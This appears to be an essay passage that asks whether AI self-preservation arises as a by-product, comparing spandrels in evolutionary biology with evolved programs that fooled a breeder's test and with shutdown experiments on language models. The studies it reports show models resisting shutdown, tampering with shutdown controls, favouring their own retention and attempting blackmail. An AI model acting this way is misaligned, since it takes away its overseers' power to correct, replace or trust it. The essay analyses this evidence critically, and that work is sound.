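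Omohundro's argument does not rely on steps one to three of the survival presumption. His chess robot might be the only one ever built, with no ancestors, rivals or copies. Gould and Lewontin objected to inferring a trait's history from its usefulness, and Omohundro makes no claim about history, so the main objection of the spandrels critique does not apply to his argument. If he is right, self-preservation would be rather like a spandrel, since it would arise from the pursuit of some other goal without having been selected for.

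Other parts of the critique do apply:

1. *Treating the trait as a separate part.* Omohundro calls self-preservation a drive, but what he derives is a policy that depends on the goal. A robot built to rescue people from fires would walk into a burning building if that saved more of them. It might protect itself in many situations and still have no general disposition to survive.

2. *Assuming good design.* The argument shows that self-preservation would be useful to an agent that pursues its goals well. A real system may pursue them badly or inconsistently, or never work out that it could be switched off. This is the gap that Maynard Smith's optimality models have to close by measuring real animals.

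3. *Explaining every result.* If a system resists shutdown, a believer can say that it wants to go on working. If it allows shutdown, the believer can say that it is hiding its intentions until it has more power. Either could be true in a particular case, but together they have the same fault as the stories about animals that flee, fight or die for their young.

Boudry and Friederich set Omohundro's argument aside as outside the scope of their paper, so their reply to Hendrycks does not refute it. Omohundro's and Hendrycks's arguments can also be combined. Developers who select AI systems for completing long tasks may be selecting for persistence in pursuing goals, and self-preservation could follow as a by-product that nobody chose. Whether developers could select for persistence without also getting self-preservation is the kind of question that Allen and her colleagues asked about the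 colours of butterfly eyespots.

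## Tests on evolved programs and trained AI models

People can use computers to test whether persistence at a task brings self-preservation with it. They can let programs copy themselves imperfectly and watch what evolves, or put a trained AI model in a situation where it might resist being switched off.

Tests on evolved programs can reveal more about origins than tests on trained AI models. A computer can store every ancestor of an evolved program, and an experimenter can rerun its history with one selection pressure removed. The AI models behind chatbots do not descend from a population of reproducing rivals. Developers start with a network of random weights and adjust them step by step so that the model gets better at predicting the next word in a huge body of text. Most then use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded actions more likely. Outsiders usually see only the finished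 model.

### Programs that copied themselves

In 1991 the ecologist Thomas Ray described Tierra, a simulated computer whose memory initially held a single program that only copied itself. Random changes and copying errors introduced variation. When the memory filled up, a routine called the reaper deleted programs, starting with old and error-prone ones. Ray wrote the rules but set no task and did not choose which programs survived, so selection was blind.

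The ancestor was 80 instructions long. Parasites soon appeared that had only 45, so they had less to copy. According to a text in the archive of Ars Electronica, an arts festival in Linz, they could not copy themselves in isolation because they lacked much of the necessary code. They ran a neighbour's copying code instead. Programs immune to the parasites evolved next, then parasites that got around the immunity, and then programs that exploited the parasites.

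Ray did not set out to produce parasites. The record shows that they were adaptations, since losing the copying code let a program leave more copies as long as hosts were nearby, though anyone who examined a parasite on its own would probably take it for a damaged program.

Tierra supports part of the survival presumption, because programs under blind selection evolved to take resources from one another. It does not support step four, the claim that the result is a general drive. Programs that evolved immunity to particular parasites were still vulnerable to new ones. Ray's programming language also gave programs no way to detect that the reaper was near, so mutation could not produce a general avoidance of death.

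In 2024 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with thousands of short, random programs instead of an ancestor. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result and split it again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over, though nobody had rewarded copying. These programs lasted because they made copies, without needing to protect themselves.

In a later system called Avida, programs evolved ways to pass a breeder's tests. Charles Ofria wanted to study evolution without any mutations that sped up copying, so he measured each new mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. The population sped up anyway. As Joel Lehman and colleagues recounted in 2018, the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received inputs that occurred only in the test. When Ofria made the test inputs resemble the ordinary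 ones, some programs evolved to use their faster code only part of the time, so they sometimes passed.

Boudry and Friederich saw no good reason to expect a hidden trait to build up while a breeder is watching. In Avida, fast copying built up as a hidden trait, even though the programs had no understanding. Selection rewarded fast copying heavily outside the test, but it might not do the same for a wish to survive.

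### By-products in simulated networks

Rerunning evolution without one of its selection pressures can show whether a trait is a by-product. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, did this with small networks that had to recognise patterns on an eight-pixel "retina" and report whether there was an object on both the left and the right side. In half of the runs, selection favoured only correct answers. In the rest, it also favoured fewer and shorter connections, but this second pressure applied only a quarter of the time. Each version had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with a population of 1,000 networks.

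| Median result | Selection for accuracy only | Selection for accuracy and cheap wiring |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the best network | 98% | 100% |
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Generations needed to adapt to a changed task | 65 | 3 |

A modular network consists of clusters with many connections inside them and few between them. When selection favoured networks with less wiring, 56 per cent of the runs produced networks that handled the left and right sides in separate clusters. None of the other runs did. When the task changed to detecting whether there was an object on either side, the modular networks adapted about twenty times faster than the others.

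Clune and colleagues also tested other explanations. They replaced the wiring cost with a random number, and they made mutations that removed connections ten times as common as mutations that added them. Neither change had the same effect as the wiring cost. They searched for perfect networks of every kind and found many that were not modular, which helps explain why selection for accuracy alone did not produce modularity.

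The record shows that selection did not build the clusters for fast adaptation. Someone who saw only the finished networks might conclude that it had, because the networks adapt quickly. That would be the confusion of present use with origin that Gould and Lewontin criticized. Clune and colleagues were tempted to call the modularity a spandrel, but added that selection for adaptability might later increase it.

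Modular networks can also arise without selection. In *Evolving complexity*, Solé and Valverde (2019) describe a model that grows a network by copying a random node along with its connections, then deleting some of those connections and adding a few new ones. The resulting networks closely resemble the networks of interacting proteins in cells, including their clusters. Solé and Valverde conclude that modularity alone is not evidence of selection. Clune's networks never gained nodes, so this process cannot explain his result, and both accounts may be right about different networks.

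The case that a trait is a by-product is strongest when someone can prove that the selected trait cannot exist without it. François, Hemery and colleagues (2015) offer such a proof for the immune system in *Phenotypic spandrel*. T cells, a type of white blood cell, have to distinguish foreign molecules from the body's own. They do so largely by how long a molecule stays bound to the cell, regardless of how many such molecules there are. This binding time is the molecule's quality, *μ*. If a cell responds when some internal signal *T* reaches a threshold *Θ*, and quantity is to make no difference, then at the critical quality *μ*c the signal must equal *Θ* for any number of molecules.

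Now take *L*₁ + *L*₂ molecules, all of critical quality, so that the signal is exactly *Θ*. Lower the quality of *L*₂ of them by a small amount d*μ*. Better molecules raise the signal, so worse ones lower it, and

*T* = *Θ* − *A* *L*₂ d*μ*,

where *A* is a positive number. The signal is now below the threshold, although the *L*₁ good molecules would have triggered a response by themselves. Adding weaker molecules has therefore cancelled the response, an effect known as antagonism.

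In François and colleagues' simplest model, the signal is the average quality of the molecules. If the threshold is 4, 100 molecules of quality 4 trigger a response. Adding 100 of quality 3 lowers the average to 3.5, and the response stops. A cell that summed the signals from all its molecules would respond more strongly to this mixture, but it would also respond to harmless molecules if there were enough of them.

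Biologists had observed antagonism in real immune cells, and the networks in earlier evolutionary simulations always developed it although nobody had selected for it. The simple model doesn't match the pattern in T cells, however. In the model, the molecules that bind most briefly interfere most, whereas in T cells the strongest interference comes from molecules just below the threshold. François and colleagues had to add further chemical steps to reproduce the T cell pattern. The proof also assumes that the signal changes smoothly, so it would not apply to a cell that could measure the single longest-bound molecule.

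Omohundro's argument about the chess robot is not a proof of this kind. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that an agent may have many goals, including respect for what people want. Self-preservation can then serve one goal and conflict with another, and what the agent does depends on how it weighs them.

### The missing history of a trained model

Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models learn, warned in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023) against explaining a feature of a finished model by its apparent purpose. Europeans once thought that small birds fed cuckoo chicks out of Christian hospitality, and only the evolutionary history made it clear that the birds were being fooled. Similarly, a pattern inside a network may be left over from early training or be a side effect that the model never uses.

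Her remedy is to examine versions of the model saved during training. She and her co-authors had found that repeated training runs produced text classifiers that fell into distinct clusters, some better than others at handling new material. They suspected that some runs were trapped in a worse cluster, but those runs might only have been slower to reach the better one. The saved versions showed that models at the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, while some others moved to another.

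She accepts that a claim about causes needs an intervention as well as observation of training. In an interview with Quanta Magazine (2025), she adapted a famous remark about biology and evolution, saying that nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights.

Nearly all tests of self-preservation examine finished models. These tests can show what triggers the behaviour, but showing when it arose would require the model's training history.

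### The shutdown tests of 2025

In 2025 Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that asking for the next problem would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it managed to answer further problems anyway.

Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of runs. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. The rate for Grok 4 was 67 per cent when it was told to allow the shutdown even if this interrupted its task, and fell to 2 per cent when it was told to put allowing the shutdown above every other instruction.

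Google DeepMind researchers Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda suspected that conflicting instructions were the cause. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They measured how often the model went straight on to the step that would shut it down. Anything else counted as a failure, even pausing to save its work, so their figures are not comparable with Palisade's.

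| Condition | Runs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

When the model failed to comply, it wrote in its reasoning that it needed to finish the maths or at least save its progress. The clearer instructions also worked on o3 and o4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, in 500 runs each.

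The last two rows of the table are the most informative, because a drive to survive should be strongest when the model faces permanent replacement and should not disappear once the maths is done. With no failures in 1,000 runs, the true failure rate is probably below 0.3 per cent. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the original test gave little evidence that the model wished to survive for its own sake, though they did not rule out a mild preference. They also noted that the model often wondered whether the shutdown message was a trick or part of the puzzle, so it may not have believed that anything was at stake.

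Their explanation has two gaps. They did not test Grok 4, the model that kept resisting after fairly clear instructions, and stopping a behaviour with an instruction does not show why it occurred. One reader commented that the models may well have worked out that staying on would help them but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, they did reason as Omohundro described.

One of the authors distinguished two kinds of reasoning in reply. The narrow kind concludes that this shutdown would stop this task. The general kind would make a model prefer to stay switched on, whatever it was doing, as a lasting result of its training. He thought the narrow kind explained everything in the test. The reader answered that the two are the same reasoning, and that a more capable model would apply it more widely. The maths test cannot settle that prediction about future models. A member of the Palisade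 team later agreed with Nanda that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks.

Thorstad adds that the test was a single task involving no serious harm, and that most of the thirteen models showed little resistance. He concludes that the test is weak evidence about systems capable of causing a catastrophe. That seems right, although three of the most capable models resisted in nearly every run when they had no instruction against it.

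### Agents that need energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, used a setting closer to biology, in which language models controlled agents on a grid. Every step used energy, and an agent died when it ran out. Agents could move, gather energy, share it, reproduce, or attack another agent and take its energy. The instructions described the world and the possible actions but did not include survival as a goal.

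In the harshest test, two agents with little energy stood next to each other, with no more energy to gather. Agents run by OpenAI's GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and two Gemini models attacked in 50 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials. In another test, agents were told to fetch treasure through a lethal poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in 33 per cent of trials, compared with 100 per cent when the path was safe. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always obeyed.

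Masumori and Ikegami conclude that training on large amounts of text gives models survival-oriented habits, but their evidence is mixed, since several strong models showed little or no sign of a survival instinct. Presenting the situation as a game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83 to 17 per cent, so the wording seems to matter a good deal. However, all the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition, so the drop would be from five attacks to one. If the wording made no difference, a gap at least that large, in either direction, would occur by chance about 8 per cent of the time.

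The agents reproduced, but their offspring ran on the same model, so the population had almost no heritable variation. Selection inside the simulation therefore cannot explain the attacks. The models already had the tendency to attack when the simulation began, and the experiment did not compare earlier and later stages of their training.

### Results from 2026

Later tests have tried to avoid conflicting instructions and scenarios that seem fictional. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models realistic office and computing tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine goes out of service. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut, such as interfering with the shutdown controls or taking another team's budget. There were seven tasks with eight versions each, and each model ran every version three times, for a total of 1,680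 runs.

Models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it.

The eight versions differed mostly in one feature at a time, so comparing them explains the behaviour better than the overall rate does. When the approved procedure could not work, the number of shortcuts rose from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Calling the task critical made no difference. When the rules allowed the shortcut, models used it in 17 of 210 runs if it helped with the task, and in only one if it didn't. In 74 of the 83 cases where it was clear from the records that the model took a shortcut for the sake of the task, it had tried the approved procedure first.

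This pattern fits reasoning about how to finish a task much better than it fits a general drive to survive. The test is limited because most of the shortcuts had nothing to do with the model's own survival, and a model might detect that it is being tested without writing that down.

Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, tested 23 models for inconsistent advice. They asked each model twice whether a company should replace one AI system with a slightly better one, giving the same performance figures both times. In one version the model played the system already in use, and in the other it played the proposed replacement. They counted how often it advised keeping the old system in the first role but installing the new one in the second.

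The rate ranged from 3.5 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 per cent for a fast version of Grok 4, and most models exceeded 40 per cent. A model that answered at random would score 25 per cent, but it would reverse itself in the opposite direction just as often. Migliarini and colleagues say that this was extremely rare, so the bias is real. It was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, because models could then use the cost of switching as an excuse.

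It is less clear that the bias is about survival. A model playing the replacement faces no shutdown, yet it also argued for itself. A model would get the same score by simply siding with whichever role it was given. Longer reasoning also reduced the bias. One version of Alibaba's Qwen3 model scored 76.6 per cent without extended reasoning and 33.2 per cent with it. If the models were working out that they must stay in service to achieve something, more reasoning should not have weakened the bias so much.

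Thorstad describes a higher-stakes test that drew attention when Anthropic published its system card for Claude 4, which reports the company's tests of the model. The model was given fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair, and it tried blackmail to prevent the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda's account of unclear instructions does not necessarily apply here. But the situation resembles the plot of a thriller, and the human writing used to train the model includes many thrillers.

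According to Fortune (2026), researchers at the University of California found that models sometimes act to keep other models from being shut down. Self-preservation cannot easily explain this behavior. The researchers suggested that models may be copying the way people protect those they care about, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

*Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (September 2026) states that choosing to stay on in a made-up scenario does not demonstrate a motive to survive. It tests whether adjusting the small model's internal activity can make it accept shutdown without changing its answers on other tasks. If so, resistance to shutdown is not tied to the model's general abilities.

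### Four possible origins

A model may resist shutdown for at least four reasons. Developers may have kept and copied the models that tended to do so (selection among models). Reinforcement learning may have rewarded finishing tasks, producing a habit of pushing past interruptions. The model may be imitating people and fictional machines in its training text. Or it may have no standing tendency and work out on each occasion that it has to stay on to do what it was asked.

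These origins predict different things, so a suitable experiment could separate any two of them.

| Origins to separate | Test | What each predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or imitation | Examine versions saved before and after reinforcement learning | Imitation: already present before. Reward: grows during it |
| Reward or reasoning about means | Tell the model that another system will finish the task equally well | Reward: still resists, from habit. Reasoning: accepts shutdown |
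| Imitation or reasoning about means | Change the wording but not the incentives, then the reverse | Imitation: the wording matters. Reasoning: the incentives matter |
| Selection or reward | Compare the models a developer released with those it rejected | Selection: more resistance in released models. Reward: resistance rises in both during training |
| Selection or imitation | Follow several generations of models trained on the same text | Selection: resistance grows. Imitation: no trend |
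| Selection or reasoning about means | Offer shutdown when the model has nothing left to do | Selection: may still resist. Reasoning: accepts shutdown |

Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues did part of this by changing the incentives, and found a clear effect. Masumori and Ikegami changed the wording and found a large but uncertain effect. Imitation and reasoning may both contribute, to different degrees in different models. Gemini 2.5 Pro complied after it had finished the maths, which is evidence against a lasting disposition in that model, whatever its source.

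On reward and imitation, the September paper cites a 2023 study by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which found that models given more reinforcement learning from human feedback more often said they would avoid shutdown. The models were answering questionnaires, and human feedback mostly rewards replies that people like, so the study does not show what happens when developers reward the completion of long tasks. Nobody seems to have run the test in the second row, where a substitute finishes the work. It would take few resources and address the central dispute between Nanda's team and its critic.

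Selection among models is the hardest origin to examine, because developers rarely publish details of the models they reject. It also works on a different timescale from the other three. If customers prefer assistants that don't give up, companies that reward persistence will do well and others will copy their methods. Reward would then explain how each model became persistent, and selection would explain why so many models are. Paul Sherman drew the same distinction in the debate over the female orgasm. Evidence that reward produced the behaviour would therefore not rule out selection. To show that selection contributed, a researcher would need to find that persistent models were copied more often because of their persistence.
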